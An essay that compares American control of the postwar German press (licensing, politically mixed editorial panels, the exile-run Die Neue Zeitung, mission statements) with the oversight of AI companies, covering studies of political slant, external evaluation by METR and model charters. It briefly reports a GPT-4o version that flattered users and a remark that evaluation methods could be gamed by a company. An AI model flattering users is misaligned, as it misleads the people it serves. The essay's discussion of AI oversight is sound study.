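After a capability shock, most of the experts would still work for the AI companies, and many would own shares in their employers. These ties are far less damning than having written for Goebbels, but the people with experience would still tend to be the people there was reason to doubt, as in 1945. That would put a reformer in the right-hand column of the table. The reformer would also lack an agreed definition of "unsuitable". Party membership was a documented fact, as a shareholding is, but political bias is a matter of opinion. In the United States, a government that screened private employees for their opinions would violate the First Amendment.

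### Editors who had been out of work for ten years

By early 1946, one of the press officers' main problems was a shortage of experienced, politically acceptable staff. OMGUS explained in the January bulletin that the Nazis had made journalists follow Goebbels's line or leave the profession, so the acceptable ones had been away from newspapers for five to ten years. The same was true of advertising, business and circulation managers. Candidates were usually recommended because they had published a newspaper in the area, but continuing to publish under the Nazis counted against them, because even those who had never joined the party had made compromises in print.

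The Americans wanted newspapers in two cities but could not license them because nobody acceptable knew how to publish a newspaper. One city had a promising board of two experienced publishers, but one of them was a state official with little time for the work. The only other candidate was an editor.

Elsewhere the Americans went ahead anyway. They licensed a newspaper with an inexperienced staff in one city because that city was a "must" on the list. Two of the licensees had been editors before 1933, but the paper ran reports five and six days old without updating them. It ignored local news and filled its columns with unedited copy from DANA, the only authorised news agency, a practice American newspapermen called "paste pot" journalism.

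The press control officer there held a weekly class in which he and the staff went over what was wrong with the previous issues. OMGUS reported slow progress and hoped the paper would be presentable in a few months. The class could work because it dealt with the staff's mistakes while they were fresh, and because the officer knew how to make a newspaper. The Americans also had a reason to be patient, since closing the paper would have left the city without one.

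A press control officer had to know how Nazi Germany had worked, speak German well enough to interview people and judge their stories, and have some knowledge of newspapers. The army was sending its men home, and by January 1946 this had cut the supply of qualified officers "almost to the vanishing point". Some of those who remained were young. Captain Pillsbury, who helped to control the Bavarian press, was 26. He told his home-town newspaper, in *Germans Given Every Chance To Run Own Newspapers, Capt. Pillsbury Says*, that Germany did have people with both the politics and the experience to run newspapers. The January bulletin was closer to the truth, since ICD officers had little reason to exaggerate a problem in their own house magazine.

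Reger had the same complaint about the *Tagesspiegel*, where the newsmen were "untainted but untrained". Frei thinks that later critics exaggerated how often the Americans licensed complete outsiders. The lack of experience was probably worse below the licensees, and there the ICD relaxed its screening. As it licensed more newspapers, more journalists who had worked through the Nazi years returned to middle and lower posts. Frei suspects that a systematic count would show a very high degree of continuity there, though nobody had made one when he wrote. So the strict screening applied to the licensees, who hired staff who could not have held a licence themselves. Judging by what the papers printed, this did less damage than one might fear. Frei finds few attempts to revive Nazi journalism in the daily press even after the Americans left, and credits this more to changes in German society than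 to training.

An AI reformer would first face the American half of this shortage, because governments pay much less than AI companies. An inspector who cannot judge how a model was trained has to accept the company's account of it. The weekly class should transfer well. An experienced person would go through last week's bad answers with the people responsible for the model, which requires no special powers but does require a teacher with enough time and knowledge.

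### Panels of political opponents

Before 1933, many German newspapers had belonged to parties or to people close to them. The ICD wanted newspapers to be independent of every party, so it preferred to put people with opposing politics in charge of the same newspaper so that no single party could control it. Frei describes panels of several licensees at first and usually two later, often a Social Democrat and a Christian conservative. Clay, however, asked for a party press in January 1946, and in their own zone the British licensed newspapers close to the parties.

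The choice was sensible because a town usually had only one licensed newspaper, so readers who disliked its politics had no other local paper to read. In a city with several competing newspapers, each could have taken its own political line and readers could have compared them.

The panels were less politically balanced than planned. The ICD had used up most of the good candidates by the time it had staffed the first big-city newspapers, and after that, Frei writes, finding anyone suitable mattered more than political balance. Social Democrats remained over-represented to the end, especially in Bavaria, where conservatives protested loudly. This was partly a result of the entry requirement, since an officer looking for visible opposition to Hitler would find many Social Democrats who had been in prison or exile, but fewer conservatives with a public record of resistance.

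Appointing a second licensee also did not guarantee that a newspaper would represent a second political view. For the *Südost-Kurier* in Bad Reichenhall, in a Catholic and conservative part of Bavaria, the Americans chose Josef Felder, a Social Democrat who had been in a concentration camp. They wanted to pair him with an established local politician from the conservative CSU, but he refused to give up his post as mayor. They chose Heinrich Haug, a weaker figure, instead. Felder and Haug got on well enough, and readers came to regard the newspaper as Felder's. Its reporting on local politics was more open than any the region had had before, but conservatives would not accept that its news was separate from its Social Democratic editorials.

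The panel in Augsburg eventually split. Johann Wilhelm Naumann, one of the licensees of the *Schwäbische Landeszeitung*, received his own licence in August 1948 and used it to publish a Catholic conservative paper. In Bamberg the archbishop complained that the licensed paper neglected Catholic interests, and the Americans licensed a second paper there in 1949. Both cities ended up with two newspapers of different politics, much as they would have under a party press.

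### The *Frankfurter Rundschau*

The best-known panel was also one of the first. On 31 July 1945 the Americans licensed seven men to publish the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, the first German-run newspaper in their zone, which appeared the next day. Emil Carlebach, Arno Rudert and Otto Grossmann were Communists, Wilhelm Knothe, Paul Rodemann and Hans Etzkorn were Social Democrats, and Wilhelm Karl Gerst was a left-leaning Catholic. The panel was mixed for a group of Hitler's opponents, but it included no liberals or conservatives. The Americans surveyed opinion of the newspaper that August.

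In October 1946 the Americans removed Gerst, apparently because of his past. In 1933 he had helped run a league for open-air theatre that worked with Goebbels's ministry on mass outdoor plays, the kind of connection the screening was meant to find. The Americans' motive is disputed. If this record disqualified Gerst in 1946, it should also have disqualified him in July 1945. Either the first check was careless, which is quite possible given the rush that summer, or the Americans had a new reason to look again at a Catholic who worked comfortably with Communists.

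Carlebach's case was different because nobody could accuse him of helping the Nazis. He had spent more than ten years in their prisons and camps, the last seven in Buchenwald, where he belonged to the prisoners' Communist underground. In August 1947 the military government withdrew his licence too. It treated him as unfit to hold one and did not have to prove in court that he had broken a press rule. His own account, *Zensur ohne Schere* ("Censorship without Scissors", 1985), describes the removal as political.

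The timing supports him. Two months later Clay made public the American turn to anti-communist campaigning, and Hartenian traces a covert campaign back to January 1947. He also cites American reports examining the *Rundschau*'s contents in January, February and March of that year, though these are weak evidence on their own, since press officers read every licensed newspaper. Carlebach was already an open Communist when the Americans chose him, which is stronger evidence because only their politics changed over the next two years. Rudert, who parted from the Communist Party in 1947, kept his licence and continued to run the newspaper with Karl Gerold, a Social Democrat who had joined as a licensee in 1946.

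The *Rundschau* became one of West Germany's leading newspapers despite Carlebach's removal. But its range of opinion had lasted only as long as the Americans approved of everyone in it. A licensee who knows he can lose his position for his politics has a reason to hold back, which makes it less useful to put opponents on the same panel.

### Who edits an AI system

Four groups at an AI company do something like an editor's work. Some write the rules for how the model should behave, including its system prompt. Others choose the text it learns from. Raters compare possible answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. A fourth group decides when a new version is ready for the public. Together they influence far more text than any newspaper editor could, but they see hardly any of it before users do.

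The people who write the rules have the most visible effect. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them.

Instructions can also reduce a slant. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted. The study measured perceptions, and people can see an accurate answer as slanted if they dislike the facts. Still, partisan annoyance does not easily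 explain why supporters of both parties saw a lean in the same direction.

Companies that try to solve the same problem get different results. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same help from opposite political sides. The score was the share of pairs in which a model treated both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, so the small differences at the top mean little. The gap to Llama 4 is too large to dismiss for that reason, and must come from how the companies built and instructed their models.

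*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest experiment on how the choice of raters affects a model. It used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to train models on the preferences of different groups. Conservatives rated the same answers as 28 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and men rated them as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. The ratings concerned tone and helpfulness, so the experiment does not show how much a one-sided group of raters would shift answers about taxes or immigration.

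The people who approve releases can overrule all the others. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements and the trial users' reactions looked good.

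### Why vetting the staff does not vet the model

The Americans could expect an honest editor to produce an honest newspaper, because he read what went into it and could strike out a sentence. No one at an AI company can do the same for a model, because its answers come from patterns in an enormous amount of text that other people wrote, mostly long before the company existed. Nobody on the staff has read more than a small fraction of that text.

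That text has a political leaning. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published all its training material. They sampled the documents and used a program to label their political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every part of the collection. The early bulk training contained much more political content than the later stages, where the developers make most of their deliberate choices. The dominant positions in the data also matched those the models took on policy questions. This is a correlation in one family of models, based on automated labels, so it does not prove that the documents caused the views. But it is what one would expect if a model gets much of its politics from its training data.

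Slant can enter even through work that has nothing to do with politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, the programs that score answers during training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models leaned left, and larger ones leaned further. Questioning the staff about their politics would not have revealed this, because they had not put any politics into the training. Companies also increasingly use AI models to rate answers, and there is no questionnaire for screening those models.

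The German newspapers had also inherited material. They employed journalists who had learned their habits under Goebbels, and they printed agency copy that the licensees had not written. But the journalists could attend a weekly class, and somebody still saw every article before it was printed. In an AI system, screening the staff is at best a safeguard against deliberate manipulation, for example by someone with a hidden financial interest or instructions from a politician. Somebody also has to test the model itself to find out what answers users get.

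### What mixed panels could do for AI

The politically mixed panel is the part of the American selection process most likely to transfer to AI. Questionnaires and graded lists required an authority that knew who was guilty, whereas a panel requires only that its members disagree and that each has enough power to object. It therefore suits a society that cannot settle which side is biased. It also suits a market in which a few companies serve most of the public, for the same reason it suited a town with one newspaper.

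Alternatively, each political camp could have its own chatbot, the AI version of the party press. Some companies already advertise chatbots to conservatives. This would avoid arguments within the company. But while a reader of two party newspapers could compare them, a person who asks a chatbot a question in private sees one answer and is unlikely to ask the other side's chatbot too.

A panel could not review individual answers because there are far too many, but it could approve the rules on political subjects, choose the questions used to test a new model, and decide how to recruit and instruct raters. Ali and colleagues found that models' toxicity fell by about 53 percent more when they kept raters' disagreements in the training data than when they replaced them with the majority's view. Toxicity is not political slant, but the finding is a reason not to collect opinions from a varied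 group and then let the largest faction win every comparison.

Requiring opponents to agree can prevent a panel from reaching any decision. On the social network X, volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 percent of proposed notes had never been published. A missing note does little harm, but a chatbot has to say something when a user asks about abortion or a disputed war. A deadlocked panel would therefore need a default, such as having the model set out the main positions and who holds them.

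It would also have to leave some questions alone. Equal treatment makes sense for disagreements about values but much less for factual claims, because one side may make more errors, as the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates did in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A panel that insisted on an equal number of corrections for each side would make a model less accurate. The Americans drew a similar line when they required licensed newspapers to keep news apart from comment.

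The hardest part is deciding who appoints the members. If the government does, it gains a say over political speech by another route, and a court may well stop it. If the company does, it can choose agreeable people or, as with Heinrich Haug, someone from the other side who won't cause trouble. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, offers a partial solution. Its members come from different countries and political backgrounds, serve fixed terms, and are paid by a separate trust, so Meta cannot simply dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling, a protection Carlebach lacked. However, the board's rulings bind Meta only on particular posts, and Meta can reject its advice on general policy. A panel for an AI system would need binding power over general rules, because it would have no individual posts to rule on, and companies have so far shown little wish to give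 that power away.

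## Employing exiles: Die Neue Zeitung

The ICD struggled to find Germans who were both politically acceptable and able to run a newspaper. For its own German-language paper, it could use some of the journalists and writers who had fled Hitler and were now serving in the US Army. They started *Die Neue Zeitung* ("The New Newspaper") in Munich in October 1945 and had more freedom than the editors of an official newspaper usually get. After a capability shock, people who know AI companies from the inside but don't answer to them could do some of the same work, though it would be harder to tell which of them to trust.

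### A newspaper in the Nazi Party's plant

The Americans printed the paper at the Munich plant of the *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi Party's chief newspaper. Bombs had wrecked the building, and a small group of American newspapermen and technicians dug the presses out of the rubble and repaired them, according to OMGUS. Sources differ on whether the first issue appeared on 17 or 18 October; the military government's bulletin gives the 18th. Eisenhower contributed a founding message.

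Ziemke writes that circulation rose from 500,000 to 1.5 million in two months, and that the paper could have sold 3 million copies with enough newsprint. In November 1946 OMGUS still reported a circulation of 1.5 million, which it blamed on the paper shortage. That was a little under 30 percent of the combined circulation of *Die Neue Zeitung* and the licensed press.

At that time the paper came out twice a week, with 14 pages an issue. About half the content was American news and opinion, and the rest was split between world and German news. It carried no advertising, so it didn't compete with the licensed newspapers for advertisers, but it did use newsprint that they could have used. It later appeared three times a week, and Time called it "the New York Times of Germany". By then the same presses also printed a picture magazine, a political monthly and a cultural digest for the military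 government.

### Editors in American uniform

Hans Habe, the first editor, was a Hungarian who grew up in Vienna and became editor of a newspaper there at 20. He then covered the League of Nations from Geneva for a Prague daily. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazis took away his citizenship and banned his books. He fought for France, escaped from a German camp in 1940 and reached the United States. The army drafted him in 1942 and trained him in psychological warfare. In 1944 he picked a group of German writers and editors to prepare newspapers for the occupation, and by November 1945 he had started 18 of them in the American zone.

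Hans Wallenberg, who succeeded Habe in 1946, had also worked on newspapers before the war. He came to Munich from the *Allgemeine Zeitung*, which the Americans published in Berlin until a licensed newspaper appeared there. Stefan Heym, a novelist who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, was another of the émigré officers.

The staff was entirely American at first, but the editors soon hired Germans, partly to train them. Erich Kästner, whose books the Nazis had burned, ran the arts pages. The younger recruits included Egon Bahr, who later helped design West Germany's policy towards the Soviet bloc, and Hildegard Brücher, who became a prominent liberal politician. Thomas Mann, Bertolt Brecht and Theodor Adorno contributed. Few of the staff had a Nazi past, but Elisabeth Noelle had followed the party line in articles for *Das Reich*, Goebbels's weekly. Her record would probably have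 barred her from receiving a newspaper licence, but not from working for a licensed newspaper.

The exiles' most obvious advantage was language. An American officer with good German could check a story, but he could seldom write an editorial that educated Germans would read for pleasure. The émigrés also knew what their readers had learned at school. They used German classical literature and the ideal of *Bildung*, the belief that a person becomes better through learning, to make American political ideas sound less foreign.

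Unlike most of the acceptable journalists inside Germany, the émigrés had also kept working. Habe was a foreign correspondent in the late 1930s, then wrote novels and broadcast to Germany. In the United States the émigrés had learned the American newspaper practices that the ICD wanted Germans to imitate. OMGUS counted a "typically American editorial page" among Wallenberg's recent improvements. Such a page kept opinion separate from news, as the ICD required of the licensed newspapers.

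The exiles' record of opposition made the ICD's questionnaires almost unnecessary, but many Germans distrusted émigrés who came back with the victors. In the first post-war years, for example, German historians mostly reacted badly to émigré colleagues who returned as guest professors. The Americans later found that some of the Iraqi exiles they relied on had little following at home. Habe's staff had the advantage that readers could judge them by their newspaper, which was on sale twice a week when there was little else to read.

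### How much freedom the editors had

Gienow-Hecht (1999) argues in *Transmission Impossible* that people like Habe and Wallenberg shaped *Die Neue Zeitung* more than Washington did. American officials had little direct influence on the paper and left the initiative to middle-ranking staff with roots in both countries. She concludes that choosing the people who carry political values abroad matters as much as choosing the values. Her account contradicts historians who see American culture abroad as a tool policymakers used to open markets, as well as those who think foreign audiences decide for themselves what to make of it.

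The editors had this freedom partly because their instructions were vague. They clashed repeatedly with senior officers, but until 1947 the officers had no clear alternative to what the editors were doing. The chain of command also helped, because Wallenberg was both the paper's editor-in-chief and the head of the ICD branch in Bavaria that supervised it. OMGUS noted his dual role without comment.

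The editors took a firmly anti-Nazi line, as their superiors wanted. But without any request from Washington, they also warned readers about communism and compared it to Nazi rule while the Western governments were still officially cooperating with the Soviet Union.

Habe's resignation seems at first to contradict this. On 5 March 1946, Winston Churchill gave his "iron curtain" speech in Fulton, Missouri. According to *The Role of Media in Democratizing Germany*, Habe ignored his instructions on how to treat the speech and played it down on the front page of 8 March, especially its anti-communist parts. Three days later he resigned over a change in the paper's procedures. He wrote afterwards that he was not suited to be a mouthpiece, even for views he agreed with.

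That account flatters him and comes from a book he published twenty years later. Still, it would explain why an editor whose paper criticised communism on its own initiative played down an anti-communist speech when officials wanted it promoted. The newsroom may also have been divided. Heym, at least, did not share the general hostility to communism, and he moved to East Germany in the early 1950s.

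The editors had no right to their freedom, and it shrank once officials decided what they wanted. In January 1947, ten months after Habe left, Clay cabled Washington that guidance on propaganda would be "fully implemented" only in *Die Neue Zeitung* and on the zone's German radio. The licensed newspapers would have to be influenced indirectly. *The Role of Media in Democratizing Germany* also cites a cable from that March listing articles the newspaper had published in support of the new anti-communist campaign. Although its editors were the most independent-minded, *Die Neue Zeitung* became one of the easiest papers for the government to direct because the government owned it.

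Gienow-Hecht describes another failed attempt to make the paper a mouthpiece of the American military, shortly before Germans ratified the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, in 1949. Her account is compatible with Clay's cable, which stated an intention, because a paper can print a set of requested articles and still be much more than a mouthpiece. But the evidence from 1947 suggests that her argument fits the first eighteen months best.

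### Decline, and the question of influence

After 1947 the émigrés lost much of their influence. Anti-communism displaced the anti-Nazi line, and many of the original staff left in frustration. The Americans had started a separate Berlin edition early in 1947, under the journalist Marcel Fodor, and they added a Frankfurt edition in June 1949. They merged the Munich and Frankfurt editions in 1951. From September 1953 the paper appeared only in Berlin, and it closed early in 1955.

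The loss of independence does not fully explain the decline of *Die Neue Zeitung*, because an entirely free newspaper would have faced the same problems. German newspapers were recovering in the same years, and they had local news, which readers wanted and a paper for the whole zone could not supply. The currency reform of 1948 made *Die Neue Zeitung* look expensive, and the paper also had trouble with distribution. The exiles had done well in a market with hardly any competition, so nobody knows how many readers they would have kept in a normal one.

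The evidence that the paper changed readers' minds is also thinner than the evidence about its editors. Gienow-Hecht used official files, private papers and interviews with surviving witnesses, which are good sources on quarrels between editors and generals, but people who worked on a newspaper are less reliable about how much it mattered. High circulation shows that Germans bought the paper, but newsprint was short and many towns had only one licensed newspaper, so they might have bought almost any newspaper.

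Ziemke mentions a survey in which half of readers preferred *Die Neue Zeitung* to any of the licensed newspapers. That is better evidence, though it measures whether readers liked the paper, not whether it persuaded them, and some may have been polite about the occupiers' newspaper. A reviewer of *Transmission Impossible* accepted that historians had underrated the paper's role but objected that the book covers little else, with little on the licensed newspapers and no comparison with German cultural propaganda in occupied France. Without such comparisons, it is hard to say how much of the paper's success came from having exiles in charge.

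### Who could do this work for AI

The exiles both understood the old system and produced a replacement for it. In AI, different people would probably do these two jobs. Most of the people who might take the exiles' role would inspect a company's model but be unable to change it, unless somebody gave them their own AI system to run.

Four groups are plausible candidates. Former laboratory staff know how companies train and instruct their models. Outside evaluators can gain similar knowledge if a company gives them access. Some researchers have left authoritarian states, where they saw political control of information firsthand. Journalists with technical training can test chatbots and explain the results to the public.

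| | Knowledge | Independence | Public trust | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exiles at *Die Neue Zeitung* | German language and culture, journalism, American practice | Proven against the Nazis; under American military orders | A large readership, but resentment of émigrés | Army pay |
| Former laboratory staff | Detailed, but soon out of date | Depends on why they left and what they signed | Rivals may call them bitter or bought | Often shares in the company |
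| Evaluators with inside access | Deep on whatever the company opens to them | Free to disagree, but the company can end the access | Mostly unknown to the public | Donors; sometimes fees or free services |
| Researchers from authoritarian states | State censorship, and sometimes the models made under it | Strong, unless relatives at home are exposed to pressure | Varies; some people will distrust foreigners | Depends on their present employer |
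| Journalists with technical training | Good on a model's answers, weak on its training | Protected by editorial rules at good newspapers | Often divided along party lines | Employers may sue AI companies or sell them content |

Former staff's knowledge of a laboratory goes out of date after they leave. Habe could be away from the German-speaking world for years and still write German, but a researcher who left a laboratory two years ago may never have worked with the methods behind its current models. Former staff would be most useful for helping investigators work out early on which records to ask for, and for training inspectors in what to look for.

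Researchers from authoritarian states have the life stories most like those of the 1945 exiles, but the resemblance is a little misleading. Habe and Wallenberg had fled the regime whose subjects they later wrote for, whereas a researcher who left China for California has fled a different system from the one a Western reformer would be repairing. Knowing how Chinese officials give orders to editors might lead someone to look for a political instruction when the training data caused the slant. That knowledge would be directly useful with Chinese open-weight models, which many Western companies and individuals run.

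Journalists can do a good deal from outside, as the *New York Times* did when it tracked the shift in Grok's answers. But it is also suing OpenAI, and other publishers sell their articles to AI companies. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's findings about a chatbot can cite the lawsuit or the contract as a reason to doubt them. Publishing the questions and answers so that anyone can repeat the test would partly solve this problem, because readers would depend less on the newspaper's word.

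### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, is the best recent example of outsiders working inside an AI company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By October, six METR employees had company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

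METR had deep access to information that included data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to its list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

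Readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

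Habe had no such right. When officials told him how to handle Churchill's speech, he could ignore them or resign, but *Die Neue Zeitung* did not print the instructions it received. METR's readers at least knew that something was missing and roughly what it concerned. The army wanted to add emphasis to what Habe printed, while Anthropic removed evidence from a report without changing its conclusion. Removing evidence does less harm to an evaluator's honesty, but the public then has to take the conclusion on trust.

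Inside access did reveal things that outsiders could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public wording was defensible, but more reassuring than the private version.

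METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and wording of a survey the company relied on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such criticism is better evidence of independence than any rule about payment, because an evaluator that only wanted to be invited back would have left it out.

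The financial ties between METR and Anthropic were fairly light. METR took no fee but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could withstand losing one company's goodwill.

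Less direct ties are harder to rule out in such a small field. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive was married to a founder of Anthropic. There is no sign that this connection affected METR's findings, and it didn't stop the criticism in May. But a hostile politician would bring it up, and the exiles in Munich had no comparable tie to explain.

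An evaluator's dependence on a company for access is more serious than its dependence on the company for money. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can withdraw it. After a review in 2025, METR said its methods at the time would not have been robust against a company trying to game them. An evaluator that depends on cooperation will learn most about the companies that cooperate, which may not be the ones with the most to hide. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would help, provided the companies did not also choose the evaluators.

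METR was studying the pace of research. An evaluator of an AI information system would need different records, such as system prompts, internal tests of political questions and figures on how often users raise politics. Anthropic's reason for redacting would be much weaker for these records. For example, knowing the share of conversations that concern an election would not save a competitor months of work, as details of a training method could. The evaluator should still protect users' privacy by publishing totals rather than individual chats.

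Someone also has to settle disputes over what a company may redact. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand METR's full report. That might work for reports on the speed of AI research, because legislators need those facts to write laws. It would be riskier for reports on political content, since members of Congress have an interest in what chatbots tell voters about them. It would be safer to have a judge read the unredacted version in private, as courts already do with trade secrets.

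Even then, most people would learn of the report only through a news story such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which attributed the finding to an independent monitoring group. *Die Neue Zeitung* reached its readers directly and could build trust over hundreds of issues, whereas an evaluator publishes a few technical reports a year and depends on journalists to explain why anyone should believe them.

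### Why quitting a company proves less than fleeing a dictatorship

Someone's departure is good evidence of independence if loyal people rarely leave. Few Nazi supporters would have given up their country, citizenship and profession to live abroad as refugees. But people leave AI companies for many reasons, including better pay at a competitor, a plan to start their own company, or exhaustion, and many still admire their old employer.

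An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that over a few years a company loses 30 percent of its internal critics and 15 percent of its other employees. Suppose that 20 percent of a dictatorship's opponents flee, compared with 0.1 percent of its supporters.

| Share of those who left who are critics or opponents | If they were half of the original group | If they were a tenth of it |
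|---|---|---|
| People who left the company | 67% | 18% |
| People who fled the dictatorship | 99.5% | 96% |

Leaving the company only doubles the odds that someone is a critic, so how likely a former employee is to be one depends mostly on how common critics were to begin with. Fleeing the dictatorship multiplies the odds by 200, so an exile is probably a critic unless critics were very rare.

The comparison slightly overstates what exile showed about a person. The Nazis drove out Jews whatever their politics, and Habe's parents were converts of Jewish origin, so exile was not always a political choice. Exile was strong evidence that a person would not serve the Nazis, but weaker evidence that the person was a democrat or would stand up to another government.

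Departing employees may also keep a financial stake in the company, because they often hold shares whose value could fall if they published something damaging. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after press reports about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His refusal is much stronger evidence of independence than resignation alone, because a loyal employee would have had no reason to accept such a loss.

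A reformer could therefore ask former staff, before they take the job, to sell their shares, obtain a written release from any promise of silence and agree not to work for an AI company for a few years after leaving it. Each condition would make candidates easier to trust but would also put off some good ones, and the government would have to compensate those it hired for part of what they gave up.

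## Writing a mission statement and making it count

The editors of *Die Neue Zeitung* worked from a written mission, which General Eisenhower set out in the first issue in October 1945. The ICD had its own statement of purpose, and Germans who published, printed or sold anything had to follow rules. An AI company's nearest equivalent is a model charter, a published document that states how the company's AI should behave and why. Anthropic calls its charter a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. An editor could read Eisenhower's aims and decide how closely to follow them, but a company has to turn its charter into training before the text affects the AI's answers, and some of the meaning can be lost in the process.

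### Purposes, standards and rules in 1945

The ICD's purpose was to give Germans information that would influence them to "understand and accept the United States programme of occupation" and to set up a stable, peaceful and acceptable government. Its mission statement listed what Germans should come to believe: that their defeat was total, that they could not rearm, that individual Germans bore responsibility for the war and its atrocities, that National Socialism had been a disaster, and that work and cooperation might bring their country back into the family of nations. ICD officers could use this list to decide which subjects to press, but not to judge whether a particular article was good.

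SHAEF's manual stated more bluntly that the Allies would control German information services "to further military and political objectives". It also set a test for the whole effort, which would succeed or fail by how far it replaced the Nazis and militarists who controlled the media with trustworthy Germans. The ICD could judge its progress on this test by counting licences and dismissals, but it could not measure feelings of responsibility this way.

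Eisenhower's aims for *Die Neue Zeitung*, which OMGUS reprinted a year later, came closer to a professional standard. The paper was to set an example for the new German press through objective news reporting, "unconditional devotion to truth" and high journalistic standards. It was also to print facts that the Nazis had suppressed and show Germans why the work ahead of them was necessary. A critic could argue that a particular story fell short of the first of these aims, but only the editors' superiors could act on the complaint. On the paper's first anniversary, Eisenhower declared that it had fulfilled its mission. OMGUS printed his verdict, but its only figures on the paper's readers were for circulation and distribution.

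The rules for Germans carried penalties. Regulation No. 1 of the Military Government of Germany bound publishers to the terms of their licences and to all its other regulations and instructions, but it did not list forbidden ideas. That list was in the Military Government's *Information Control Instruction No. 1*, which bound booksellers, lending libraries and others who worked without a licence. They could not distribute anything that spread Nazi, racist, fascist, anti-democratic or militaristic ideas, fostered disrespect for the United Nations (then the wartime alliance), or interfered "in any way" with military government. These bans also affected licensed editors, because nobody could lawfully sell a newspaper that broke them.

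A Military Government court could impose any lawful punishment on anyone it convicted of breaking the regulation. A bookseller would know that a volume of Hitler's speeches was banned, but might not know whether a popular history of the Prussian army counted as militaristic, or whether a pamphlet complaining about rations interfered with military government. Vague bans with heavy penalties encourage people to avoid whole subjects.

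The occupiers could write precise rules when they wanted to. Their conditions for political parties' handbills, printed just before the Military Government's *Instructions to Chiefs of German Police Agencies*, barred news and advertising. Each handbill had to state the party, the people responsible and their addresses, the printer and the number of copies. A party that broke the conditions could lose permission to publish them.

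| Text | Example | Type | How to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD statement of purpose | Convince Germans that they cannot rearm | Purpose | Impossible; a poll could only show whether Germans believed it |
| Eisenhower's aims | Set an example of objective reporting | Standard | Compare particular articles with the standard and argue about them |
| Regulation No. 1 | Publish only with a licence | Enforceable rule | Ask to see the licence |
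| Instruction No. 1 | Do not distribute militaristic ideas | Enforceable but vague rule | Ask a military court to interpret the material |
| Handbill conditions | Name the person responsible | Enforceable and precise rule | Read the handbill |

The most precise rules covered responsibility and labelling, and an official could apply them without judging anyone's politics. The rules about ideas were less precise, and in 1945 the American army had to interpret them.

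### Teaching by example and risking unpopularity

Eisenhower's first useful idea was that the newspaper should teach by example. Germans had been told what to think for twelve years, and a lecture on press freedom from the occupiers would have sounded like more of the same. A newspaper could instead show them plain news reports, with the editor's opinion on a separate page. German journalists could copy this method without accepting the Americans' politics. Promising to set an example also exposed the Americans to criticism, because anyone who had read the promise could point out when their paper fell short.

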